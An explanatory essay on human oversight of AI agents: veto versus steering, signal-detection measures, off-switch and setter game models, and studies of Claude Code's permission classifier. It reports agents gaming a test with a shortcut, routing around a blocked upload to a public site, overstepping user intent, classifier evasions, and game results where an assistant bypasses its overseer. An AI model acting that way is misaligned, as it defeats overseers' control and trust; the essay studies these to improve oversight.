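# Approving finished AI work or steering it along the way: which catches more subtle failures

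## Two ways to oversee work done by an AI

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person watches what the system does and steps in when something goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide it into monitoring, or noticing a problem, and intervention, or acting on it. Intervention comes in two forms. In accept-or-reject oversight, the overseer can only approve or refuse a proposal or a finished piece of work. In shaping oversight, the overseer can change the work while it is under way by editing the plan, correcting a step or redirecting the AI. Many products offer both, and it is not obvious which catches more of the subtle errors.

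Suppose a company asks an AI agent (a system that plans a task and carries it out with software tools) to build a sales forecast. The agent pulls past orders from a database, picks a growth rate and returns a spreadsheet with a chart. One customer placed a huge one-time order last spring, and the agent has counted it as ordinary demand. A manager who receives only the finished file sees sums that add up and a plausible rising line. She can approve or refuse the file, but she sees no reason to refuse it.

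Now suppose the agent shows her its assumptions before it calculates anything. She remembers the order and removes it, and the agent continues from the corrected figure, so the finished forecast never contains the error. But she could also have removed an order that was the start of a long contract, and made a sound forecast worse. And if the agent later joins two tables incorrectly, checking the assumptions won't reveal the mistake.

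### The range between a veto and a say in the work

Several forms of oversight fall between rejecting a finished file and shaping every part of it. They differ in when the overseer acts and what she can change.

| Arrangement | When the overseer acts | What she can change |
|---|---|---|
| Veto on finished work | After the task | Whether anyone uses the result |
| Veto on each action | Before each step | Whether that step happens |
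| Editing a plan | Before the work starts | Assumptions, methods, order of steps |
| Correcting at checkpoints | At stops during the task | Work so far and the steps to come |
| Interrupting a run | Whenever she chooses | The direction of the remaining work |
| Rewarding steps in training | Before anyone uses the AI | How the AI tends to work on later tasks |

Although a veto on each action operates during the task, through permission prompts (requests to approve or refuse one action before the agent takes it), it is still accept-or-reject oversight. The manager can block a database query but cannot write a better one. Rejecting finished work can also become a slow kind of correction, if she explains why she refused the forecast and the agent tries again. In training, which is further removed from any single task, developers can reward good intermediate steps (process supervision) or only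 good final results (outcome supervision).

Engineers have ranked degrees of automation for decades, starting with Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for undersea teleoperation, as the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles for the user of an AI agent: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In one example, the same agent, with the same tools, researches the economic impact of generative AI. A collaborator edits the agent's plan directly and can take over if the agent starts inventing references. A consultant can pause the agent and ask for changes but may be unable to edit the output directly. An approver gives approval in specified risky situations, and an observer only watches. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate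 from capability. Developers choose how much users can steer an agent, and they can require even a very capable one to stop and ask.

### What the overseer can do and what the overseer knows

The power to accept or reject an agent's work is different from knowledge of the steps behind it, but people often confuse the two. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls them "causal power" and "epistemic access", and holds that effective oversight needs both, along with self-control and the right intentions. A manager who can only veto the work might have a full trace, meaning the record of steps, reasoning and screenshots that an agent shows its user, while another might be free to edit a plan for a market she knows nothing about.

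An overseer may also lack either working controls or the information needed to use them. Sterz and colleagues call controls that make no real difference, such as a broken stop button, "pseudo-options". In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that builders of agents tend to supply buttons for intervening but neglect the information a person needs to use them, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

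People also mix up how much they know with how much control they have. In a drone-crash experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one. If an experiment gives one group the finished file and another group the steps plus the right to edit them, and the second group finds more errors, readers cannot tell whether seeing the steps or editing them made the difference.

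### Counting what gets caught

A subtle failure is an error that leaves the work looking complete and passes the obvious checks. Passi and Singh observed one in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on fruit fly data. The agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with a small light on and with it off, averaging each fly's speed first and then averaging across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within tolerance and passed the test. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong."

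The same laboratory also ran into a simpler problem. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that carelessly moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs without errors, and the plot looks reasonable.

Nobody steered the agent out of the one-fly shortcut. The team found it afterwards by reviewing how the agent had reached its answer. This supports the value of knowing how the work was done, since finding the shortcut didn't require the power to change the work along the way.

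Errors like these are hard to count because nobody knows how many went unnoticed. Experimenters therefore often plant errors, called seeded defects. Because they know where each one is, they can calculate the detection rate, the share of flawed items that the overseer identifies as flawed. They also need to count false alarms, cases where the overseer rejects sound work or wrongly changes it. The method's weakness is that seeded defects are only as subtle as the experimenters make them.

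Suppose a reviewer checks 100 outputs, of which 10 are flawed. She catches 4 of the flawed ones and wrongly rejects 5 sound ones. Her detection rate is 40%, and her false-alarm rate is 5 out of 90, or 5.6%. Of the 91 outputs she accepts, 6 are flawed, or 6.6%, compared with 10% without review. Her review helps, but people who are told the work was reviewed might expect a larger improvement.

Her accuracy is misleading. She decides correctly on 89 of the 100 outputs (4 rightly rejected, 85 rightly accepted), but someone who approved all 100 without opening them would be right about 90.

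Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to AI oversight, deals with this by separating two quantities. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell flawed work from sound work. The criterion is how much doubt she needs before she rejects. The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

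where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. For this reviewer d′ is about 1.3. A more suspicious colleague who catches 8 of the 10 flawed outputs and wrongly rejects 28 sound ones also comes out at about 1.3. He has twice her detection rate and no better an eye. He simply says no more often, and somebody has to deal with 28 pieces of good work that he turned down.

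Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found this pattern in an extreme form. They asked five AI models to check recommendations that were either right or contained one planted error, and varied how detailed a trace came with each. Detection stayed above 99%, but in the most susceptible model, false alarms rose from 58% of correct recommendations to 96% as the traces grew longer. Because the overseers were AI models and the evidence against each planted error was always on display, the experiment provides little evidence about how humans handle subtle failures. It does show why detection rates should be reported together with false-alarm rates.

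Studies of oversight also mix up three outcomes: how many errors the overseer found, how good the final work was, and how confident the overseer felt. The first two can differ sharply when the overseer shapes the work along the way. The manager who struck out the one-off order removed an error before the forecast existed, so a count of errors found in finished forecasts would leave it out. A fair test would run the same task with and without her and compare the quality of the final work. Confidence can also be a poor guide to both errors found and quality. In an interview with Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, one programmer described shipping a feature in Go, a programming language the programmer had not known a month earlier. The programmer had read every line and said the lines "looked legit."

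### Automation bias and the trouble with watching

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. As early as 1983, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and flight decks, explained why people whose only job is to monitor an automatic system tend to do it badly.

She argues that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest, which usually includes watching the automation. But even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Forcing the operator to keep a log does not fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The operator also cannot check each of the computer's decisions, because the company installed the computer to decide faster and consider more factors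 than a person can. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to contain.

Stepping in also takes skill. Bainbridge held that people develop the necessary knowledge by using it, and that they need time to build a picture of the plant's current state. Manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been watching lacks that feel when she has to act.

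This supports shaping to a fair extent, because a manager who has worked through the assumptions knows the forecast in a way that the recipient of a finished file does not. But the half-hour limit concerns displays on which little happens, and reading a spreadsheet at one's own pace is a different task. Bainbridge also noted that manual operators notice odd behaviour in the variables they use for control but may be just as poor at noticing changes in others. Similarly, a manager who edits the growth rate would be alert to problems with it but might miss problems elsewhere in the forecast.

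Frequent small approvals also become boring. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many are clicking by reflex.

### How developers describe their own oversight

In practice, people mix these forms of oversight. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Their paper, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, sorts the answers into four kinds of work. Developers set limits in advance, for instance by listing things the agent may never delete. They plan jointly with the agent, breaking a task into small pieces or writing the crucial lines of code themselves. They also monitor the agent while it runs, and they review the result afterwards.

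Monitoring was rare. Most interviewees never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning, and a few found that correcting an agent mid-run did not work well. One would stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again. So the interviewees mostly guided the agent before a run and judged its work afterward.

When developers reviewed the finished work, they took passing tests as proof that code was correct, skimmed summaries, and trusted the agent when they did not know the subject. Some also assumed the agent had followed the agreed plan, and checked the plan instead of the code. This suggests that shaping has a drawback, since a person who helped write the plan may check the result less carefully. We can't tell from the interviews whether that happens often, because Dhanorkar and colleagues recorded what developers said and did not count errors. Twelve of the 17 developers also worked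 at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and the developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, which made it easier to skip monitoring.

Passi and Singh similarly divide oversight into auditing after the fact, monitoring in real time, and steering, by which they mean only configuration and guidance before a run. They find problems with all three. A user auditing one answer to a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents would have had to read 90 messages between five cooperating agents, 7,230 words in all. Monitoring involves just as much detail, under time pressure. Steering requires the user to foresee what will go wrong, and a user who spells out every detail has done much of the work the agent was meant to save.

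These difficulties are greater now because there is more work to review and the reviewer has seen less of it being done. The leading models can complete benchmark software tasks that would take a person hours, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). The study covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. By Anthropic's automated classification, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to around 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

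## What a power to refuse is worth: two simple models

Computer scientists and political scientists have each built a simple model of the power to refuse. The proposer and the reviewer want the same outcome in the computer scientists' model but different outcomes in the political scientists' model, where the power to refuse can be worth much less.

### Why a perfect veto never hurts

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with one possible action, whose value to a human, u, may be negative. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait while the human decides whether to press the off switch. The human knows u, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's goal is to maximise the human's payoff.

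A robot that decides alone can do no better than to act when the average value E[u] is positive and switch itself off otherwise, which yields max(E[u], 0). If it waits, a human who chooses well lets it act when u is positive and stops it when u is negative. Each case is then worth max(u, 0), and on average

E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0).

The proof is that max(u, 0) is always at least u and at least 0, so its average is at least E[u] and at least 0. Waiting is strictly better whenever the action might turn out either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that the expected value of information is never negative, since the robot learns from the human's decision whether u is above or below zero.

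"The Off-Switch Game" examines whether a robot has a reason to disable its off switch, and shows that it has none when the human is rational. The inequality behind that result also gives the value of a veto to the person who holds it. Suppose a proposal is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Without any check, it is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. A perfect veto turns every −20 into 0 and raises the average to 7. A reviewer who catches only 40% of the bad proposals lets through the other 60%, which lowers that average by 3.6, to 3.4.

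Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also allow for human error. In their extreme case, a self-driving car takes a toddler to preschool alone, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. If the human makes many mistakes and the robot is fairly sure what she wants, it serves her better by acting without waiting for her decision. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly shows that, with a fallible human, a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

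The formula for human error in the original game fits subtle failures badly, though. It sets the probability that the human allows an action at 1/(1 + e^(−u/β)), where a larger β means a more error-prone human. Under this formula, mistakes are rare when much is at stake, and the human allows a harmful action less than half the time, however large β is. It therefore can't describe the reviewer who approves 60% of the proposals worth −20.

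### Repairing what the reviewer catches

If the same reviewer fixes each bad proposal she catches, that proposal is worth +10 instead of 0. She catches 40% of the 30% that are bad, or 12% of all proposals, so fixing them raises the average by 1.2, from 3.4 to 4.6.

But changes can also spoil sound work, as the manager's could have spoiled the sales forecast. If steering reduces the value of a share d of the good proposals to 0, it loses 7d in value. This loss cancels steering's advantage of 1.2 over the veto when d is about 17%.

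The −20 doesn't affect that comparison. If both kinds of overseer catch the same bad proposals, they prevent the same harm, and the choice between them depends only on how much good work one repairs and how much the other leaves intact. Severe failures are a reason to improve detection, but they don't favour either form of oversight unless the two differ in what they catch.

The assumption of equal detection therefore matters most, and there is no strong reason to expect it to hold. Checking a plan early exposes different errors than checking a spreadsheet late. The table keeps the veto's detection rate at 40% and changes one feature of steering at a time.

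| Steering | Average value before any damage | Share of good proposals it can ruin before the veto is as good |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 40%, repairs to +10 | 4.6 | 17% |
| Catches 40%, repairs to +5 | 4.0 | 9% |
| Catches 50%, repairs to +10 | 5.5 | 30% |
| Catches 30%, repairs to +10 | 3.7 | 4% |

If steering catches fewer than about 27% of the bad proposals, it loses to the veto even when it damages nothing.

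The example also assumes that reviewing is free and that the reviewer with a veto never refuses good work, but real reviewers do refuse some. The reviewer from the earlier example caught 40% of flawed outputs and refused 5.6% of sound ones, while her suspicious colleague caught 80% and refused 31%. With the stakes used here, her veto brings the average to about 3.0 and his to about 3.6. If a bad proposal cost 5 instead of 20, her average would be 5.7 and his would be 4.5, and his 4.5 is worse than the 5.5 the company would get with no review. Which reviewer the company should prefer therefore depends on what its failures cost.

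*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to a series of steps. The human can shut the agent down or substitute a different action, but only if the agent asks. In one simulation, an agent had to cross a grid that contained lava. The simulated human knew nothing about the agent's goal and picked at random among moves that avoided the lava. Once the agent had learned when to ask and the human had learned when to step in, the agent completed its task with no safety violations. This suggests that even crude corrections can be useful, at least when the danger is easy to recognise.

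### When the AI knows something the overseer does not

The human in the off-switch game knows what the action is worth, but someone who oversees a capable agent often doesn't, because the agent has read files that she hasn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) changes the game so that each side may see only part of the situation.

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. Her AI assistant has a script that works on only one of the versions, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Running the script has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

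| Her system | Script for 1.0 | Script for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the overseer should refuse on version 1.0, where an unknown script is worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The overall value is 1. The best policy is for the assistant to run the older script without asking and wait only when it holds the newer one, which bypasses the overseer half the time even though she is perfectly rational. This raises the value to 7/4, partly because the older script can do little harm and partly because she can now infer that the assistant holds the newer script whenever it asks.

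Garber and colleagues also prove that an assistant able to pass on everything it has observed can always defer to her without loss. In this example, she would then approve only matching scripts, and the value would be 2. But the human in their model can still only say yes or no. If she could order a script for the version she runs, and the assistant could supply it, every run would succeed and the value would be 4. Full information therefore raises the value of her veto from 1 to 2, and the power to change the script adds another 2. She can use that power without knowing which script the assistant had.

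Giving the overseer more information can lead the assistant to consult her less. In a variant with three system versions, the best policy is for the assistant to ask about every script when she knows only the first digit of her version number. When she knows the whole number, the best policy is for it to run one kind of script without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. These results assume a single decision, free feedback and a rational overseer who shares the assistant's payoff.

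A request for approval may also fail as a warning. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, imagines a warehouse robot that has detected a failing shelf bracket the floor operator can't see. Fetching an item at speed is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and the operator puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. By her estimate the action is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so she would allow it. Asking would lower the payoff by 100 and wouldn't change her decision, so the robot makes the dangerous grasp without asking.

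If both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she stops it whenever it asks, and the average value to her rises from 49 to 271. Tong describes the same problem with a non-technical chief executive and a coding agent whose change to the login code will expose a hidden bug. A prompt that appears before both safe and dangerous actions helps neither her nor the executive, because it gives them no reason to revise the estimate of +49.

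### Take it or leave it

In all these games the proposer wants what the reviewer wants. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, drop that assumption. They study an official who proposes a public budget that voters can only accept or reject, and assume the official wants the largest budget that will pass. If voters reject the proposal, a fallback set in advance by law takes effect.

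In this model, outcomes are points on a line, with the fallback at 0, the reviewer's ideal at 4 and the proposer's ideal at 10. Each of them prefers outcomes closer to their own ideal. The fallback and 8 are both 4 units from the reviewer's ideal, so she is just willing to accept 8, and a proposer who knows this offers it. Without a veto she would get 10, and with the power to amend she would change the proposal to 4. The veto therefore brings the result 2 units closer to her ideal, and the power to amend brings it another 4.

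An offer of 8 leaves her as well off as refusing, so the proposer takes the whole gain from their agreement. A worse fallback gives the proposer more power. If the fallback were 2 instead of 0, the most the proposer could get would be 6, and if it were 4, she would refuse any increase. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. Voters will approve more for the new bridge the worse the old one is, although in a standard cost-benefit analysis the best size for a new bridge does not depend on the old one's quality.

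School budget votes in Oregon provided a test. Each district's fallback was set by a state formula based on its 1916 spending, and in many districts it was too low to keep the schools open. Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analysed the 1971 votes in 111 districts. After adjusting for income, tax price and students per household, they estimated that officials proposed 14.3% more where the fallback was just too low to run the schools than where it was just high enough. Voters responded to the fallback as they perceived it, and they acted as if they didn't know about state aid, so refusing looked more dangerous than it was.

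The theory did worse at predicting what followed a refusal. Voters turned down the first proposal in 42 of the districts. Romer and Rosenthal's model implied that officials would return with smaller and smaller budgets, but in 19 of the 42 the second proposal was no lower than the first, and in only 10 was it more than 2% lower. All 42 districts eventually passed a budget. Ladha and colleagues suggest that officials may have expected more supporters to turn out as the threat of closed schools came nearer. Voters who refused a budget usually got little or no reduction in the next one, and this suggests that rejection works poorly as a slow form of correction.

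A change in the law allowed a more direct test of the fallback's effect. From 1987 through 1990, Oregon districts that lost a vote could still spend at least as many dollars as the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to use the threat of the fallback to get large budgets approved.

### Why a legislature might give up the power to amend

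Legislatures often give up the power to amend, which is odd if that power is worth so much. In the US House of Representatives, committees prepare bills for the full chamber. Members can amend a bill freely under an open rule, but under a closed rule they can only choose between the bill and the status quo. The House has repeatedly voted to impose such restrictions on itself. *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel, 1987) explains why a majority might do so.

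A committee that studies a subject learns what a policy would do in practice. Under an open rule, the other members can use whatever the committee reveals to rewrite the bill to suit themselves, so the committee has a reason to be vague and little reason to do the research. Under a closed rule, the other members can only accept or reject the bill. The committee can then build some of its own preferences into the bill, but it needs to know what the bill will do to benefit from that.

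Suppose members who decide without research would miss their target by 3 units, in a direction nobody can predict, while an informed committee would miss it by 1 unit in its own favour. The members are better off accepting the committee's bill than amending it without research. This advantage disappears if the committee's aims are too far from theirs, or if the research takes the committee too much effort.

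*The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2017) reports a laboratory test of a later version of this theory, in which two committee members advise the legislature. The members improved its decisions by providing useful information even when their interests differed from the legislature's. This makes a veto over an expert's proposal look better than it does in the Oregon votes. It also suggests a drawback of amending that the repair example omits, because that example assumes the proposals are equally good whichever power the reviewer holds.

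### An AI need not have aims of its own

Committees and school superintendents want things for themselves, but an AI might not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw this contrast when they compare their robot with an employee. They assume that there is no "inherent misalignment" between human and robot, and that misalignment arises because nobody can specify in advance a reward that produces the right behaviour in every situation.

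An agent that mistakes a one-time order for ordinary demand isn't trying to get a bigger forecast approved, and it hasn't worked out the largest error the manager would tolerate. Its estimates may be too high in one forecast and too low in the next. It also doesn't need the promise of a closed rule to do research, because its developers and users can decide how many files it reads and how long it works. The case for closed rules therefore applies only weakly to AI. The model of take-it-or-leave-it bargaining applies somewhat better if developers train an AI on approval, since such training favours whatever reviewers will accept.

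The fallback matters even if the proposer has no preferences of its own. Suppose the earlier proposal, a forecast worth +10 or −20, reaches the manager an hour before a board meeting, when refusing it would leave her with no forecast, an outcome worth −15. She should still refuse a bad forecast if she spots it, but each refusal now saves her 5 instead of 20. If she detects 40% of bad forecasts, the average value with a veto is only 1.6. If she has time to repair the ones she catches, the average is still 4.6, and her changes could ruin up to 43% of the good forecasts before a veto would serve her better.

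## Permission prompts in a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets a user approve each step or have a second AI model do it. Both can allow or refuse an action, so comparing them shows how much it matters who does the approving.

In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system, such as one to list or erase files). The user reads the request and decides whether to allow it. In auto mode, a model called a classifier decides whether to allow or block each action instead. Anthropic made auto mode the starting mode for most subscribers in August 2026 and later extended it to every plan.

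### How the classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a procedure in which edits to project files and actions that only read files go ahead without review, while shell commands and most other actions go to the classifier. The classifier's first stage immediately allows or blocks the action, leaning towards blocking. If it blocks the action, a second stage reasons through whether to allow it, which removes most of the false alarms.

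The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they couldn't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removed the results of earlier actions, because a web page or file can contain hostile instructions. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier has no evidence of whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

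When the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Blocking a command therefore seldom ends the task, unlike in the simple veto model, where a refused proposal is worth nothing. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the agent had to ask the user what to do next.

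### One dangerous command per session

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

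The testers refused the command in 143 sessions (13.6%), and the classifier blocked it in 937 (89.0%). Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people refused 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both stopped the command in 137 sessions and both allowed it in 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
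| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier and the testers would together have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, if either could block a command. That is about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that got past the classifier. If they had refused 13.6% of those commands, they would have caught about 16. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too, which makes a person a poor backup for it.

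The testers' low score is weak evidence against accept-or-reject oversight itself, because the classifier was also limited to allowing or refusing, and it caught more than six times as many as they did.

People refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Part of that fall could come from differences between testers, since someone who approves everything quickly might also get through more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the timing of the dangerous commands.

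### How far to trust the comparison

With 1,053 testers, the 95% interval around 13.6% runs from roughly 12% to 16%, so chance isn't much of a worry. But Anthropic was studying its own product and had a commercial reason to want users to leave the agent running. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who discussed the study on his weblog, accepted that constant permission prompts don't produce safe behaviour. He also pointed out that the classifier still let 11% of the commands through, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims.

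The testers also had no code of their own to lose. A developer with unsaved work on the machine has more reason to read a deletion command, so 13.6% may be too low an estimate for people who care about the outcome.

The commands were blatantly dangerous, which affects both scores. Failing to refuse one mostly shows that the tester didn't read it or didn't care, not how well she would judge a command whose danger is hard to see. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a routine command that clears old build files. In one project it removes only files the agent can regenerate, while in another, with a different build script, it deletes the source code and its history. The command's text is identical in both, so neither a careful reader nor a classifier can tell the two cases apart from the text alone.

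Anthropic's engineers also ran a small but more realistic test on 52 actions from real sessions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses they examined, it had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Outside testers whom Anthropic paid to look for weaknesses also got some attacks past the classifier, though fewer after Anthropic strengthened it.

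On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the classifier blocked just 0.4% of the sound ones. The first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of the 52 overeager actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of the sound ones.

Even a 0.4% false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real catches. If 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous, the classifier would stop about 8 of them along with 40 safe actions, so five out of six blocks would be false alarms. That is tolerable mainly because a false alarm usually leads to only one retry.

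Anthropic did not publish how often the testers refused sound commands. Users of Claude Code refuse about 3% of permission prompts, and if the testers refused sound commands at that rate, their d′ would be about 0.8 and the classifier's about 3.9. These values are rough because they combine different groups of people, different commands and different versions of the classifier, but false alarms are unlikely to close a gap that large.

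The engineers were more cautious than the August announcement about what the classifier replaces. They called it a substantial improvement for someone who had been skipping all checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who approves each action carefully. The testers evidently weren't approving carefully, so the study can't show how a person who did would compare.

### Refusing commands and refusing plans

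Claude Code can also draw up a plan and wait for approval before it edits anything. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single actions, and takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

A refusal rate is the share of all proposed commands that a user refuses, while a detection rate is the share of flawed commands that the user catches. If 10 of 1,000 commands are dangerous, a user who refuses 30 has a refusal rate of 3%, whether those 30 include all of the dangerous commands or none. A perfect reviewer would refuse only the 10 dangerous commands and so have a lower refusal rate, 1%.

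Refusing a plan can also be a way to revise it. The user can keep planning and tell the agent what to change, or open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. Many of the 39% may therefore be ordinary revisions to plans without errors.

A survey of 203 developers supports this reading. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked them why they step in while a coding agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. People can judge direction and scope from a plan because they know what they wanted. The survey did not measure whether they also find a plan's subtle errors, which would require planting errors in plans and counting how many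 people catch.

### Does the design of prompts cause the carelessness?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use the term "approval fatigue" for the loss of close attention that comes from answering too many prompts. They blame the design of agents more than the users. A user has her own work to do while she supervises. To judge a prompt properly, she needs to remember the agent's plan, what it has done and what might follow, and current interfaces don't help her keep track of this. Because most requests are routine, she falls into quick, habitual decisions and can't easily break the habit when an unusual request arrives.

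Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument about lost skills from industrial operators to people who supervise AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer." They also warn of a feedback loop. If developers count approvals as successes and train agents on them, the agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed requests that discourage scrutiny.

This position paper draws on earlier research and doesn't test its argument with a new experiment. In Anthropic's study, the share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from 17% to 5%, which fits the argument. But the testers missed about 83% even early in a session, so fatigue from repeated prompts can explain only a small part of their failure.

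What the prompt shows appears to matter too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests permission prompts on violations that are often hard to see. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoice rows and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

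Eighty volunteers, 20 for each version of the prompt, each made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. The d′ column is calculated from the pooled refusal rates.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests refused | Sound requests refused | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.4 | 23 s |
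| Details, user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 | 39 s |
| The same facts, linked into a statement of the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.8 | 33 s |

The volunteers became somewhat more inclined to refuse, but they also got better at telling unsafe requests from sound ones. Most of the improvement came from showing them more information. The last step only reorganised that information, and its effect was uncertain because the statistical interval included zero. Half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, which would make anyone more suspicious than a developer who sees one unsafe request in a thousand.

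Better prompts take longer to read. At the median time per decision, 100 decisions would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the fullest version. The volunteers also rated the fuller prompts as considerably more work. People may therefore find it hard to keep using these prompts all day, even though they help with judging individual requests.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that fewer prompts did not get more careful answers. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. Participants who were asked to approve each action, based on a plain-language description, blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed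 94.1% of the actions the task required.

A second group first set standing rules to allow, forbid or be asked about spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose to be asked in 114 of their 140 rules. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but when a prompt involved overreach, people approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every action. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because people in the second group saw only the prompts their own rules triggered. For a third group, a model let 8 routine actions through and sent the other 10 to the person for approval, including all 7 cases of overreach. People still approved 46.1% of those 7. Selecting the right actions for review didn't help much as long as a person made the final decision.

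The 59.6% in Yan's first group is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, but the groups differed in too many ways to attribute the gap to any one difference. Yan's participants answered fewer prompts, read plain language instead of code, and saw bad requests much more often. Still, the gap suggests that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on what people can catch.

Experience with code doesn't seem to make people careful about prompts. Among the developers who told Wu, Wermke and colleagues that they carefully review most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approve at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference is small enough to be chance. These are self-reports, but they suggest that Anthropic's testers weren't unusual in clicking through prompts.

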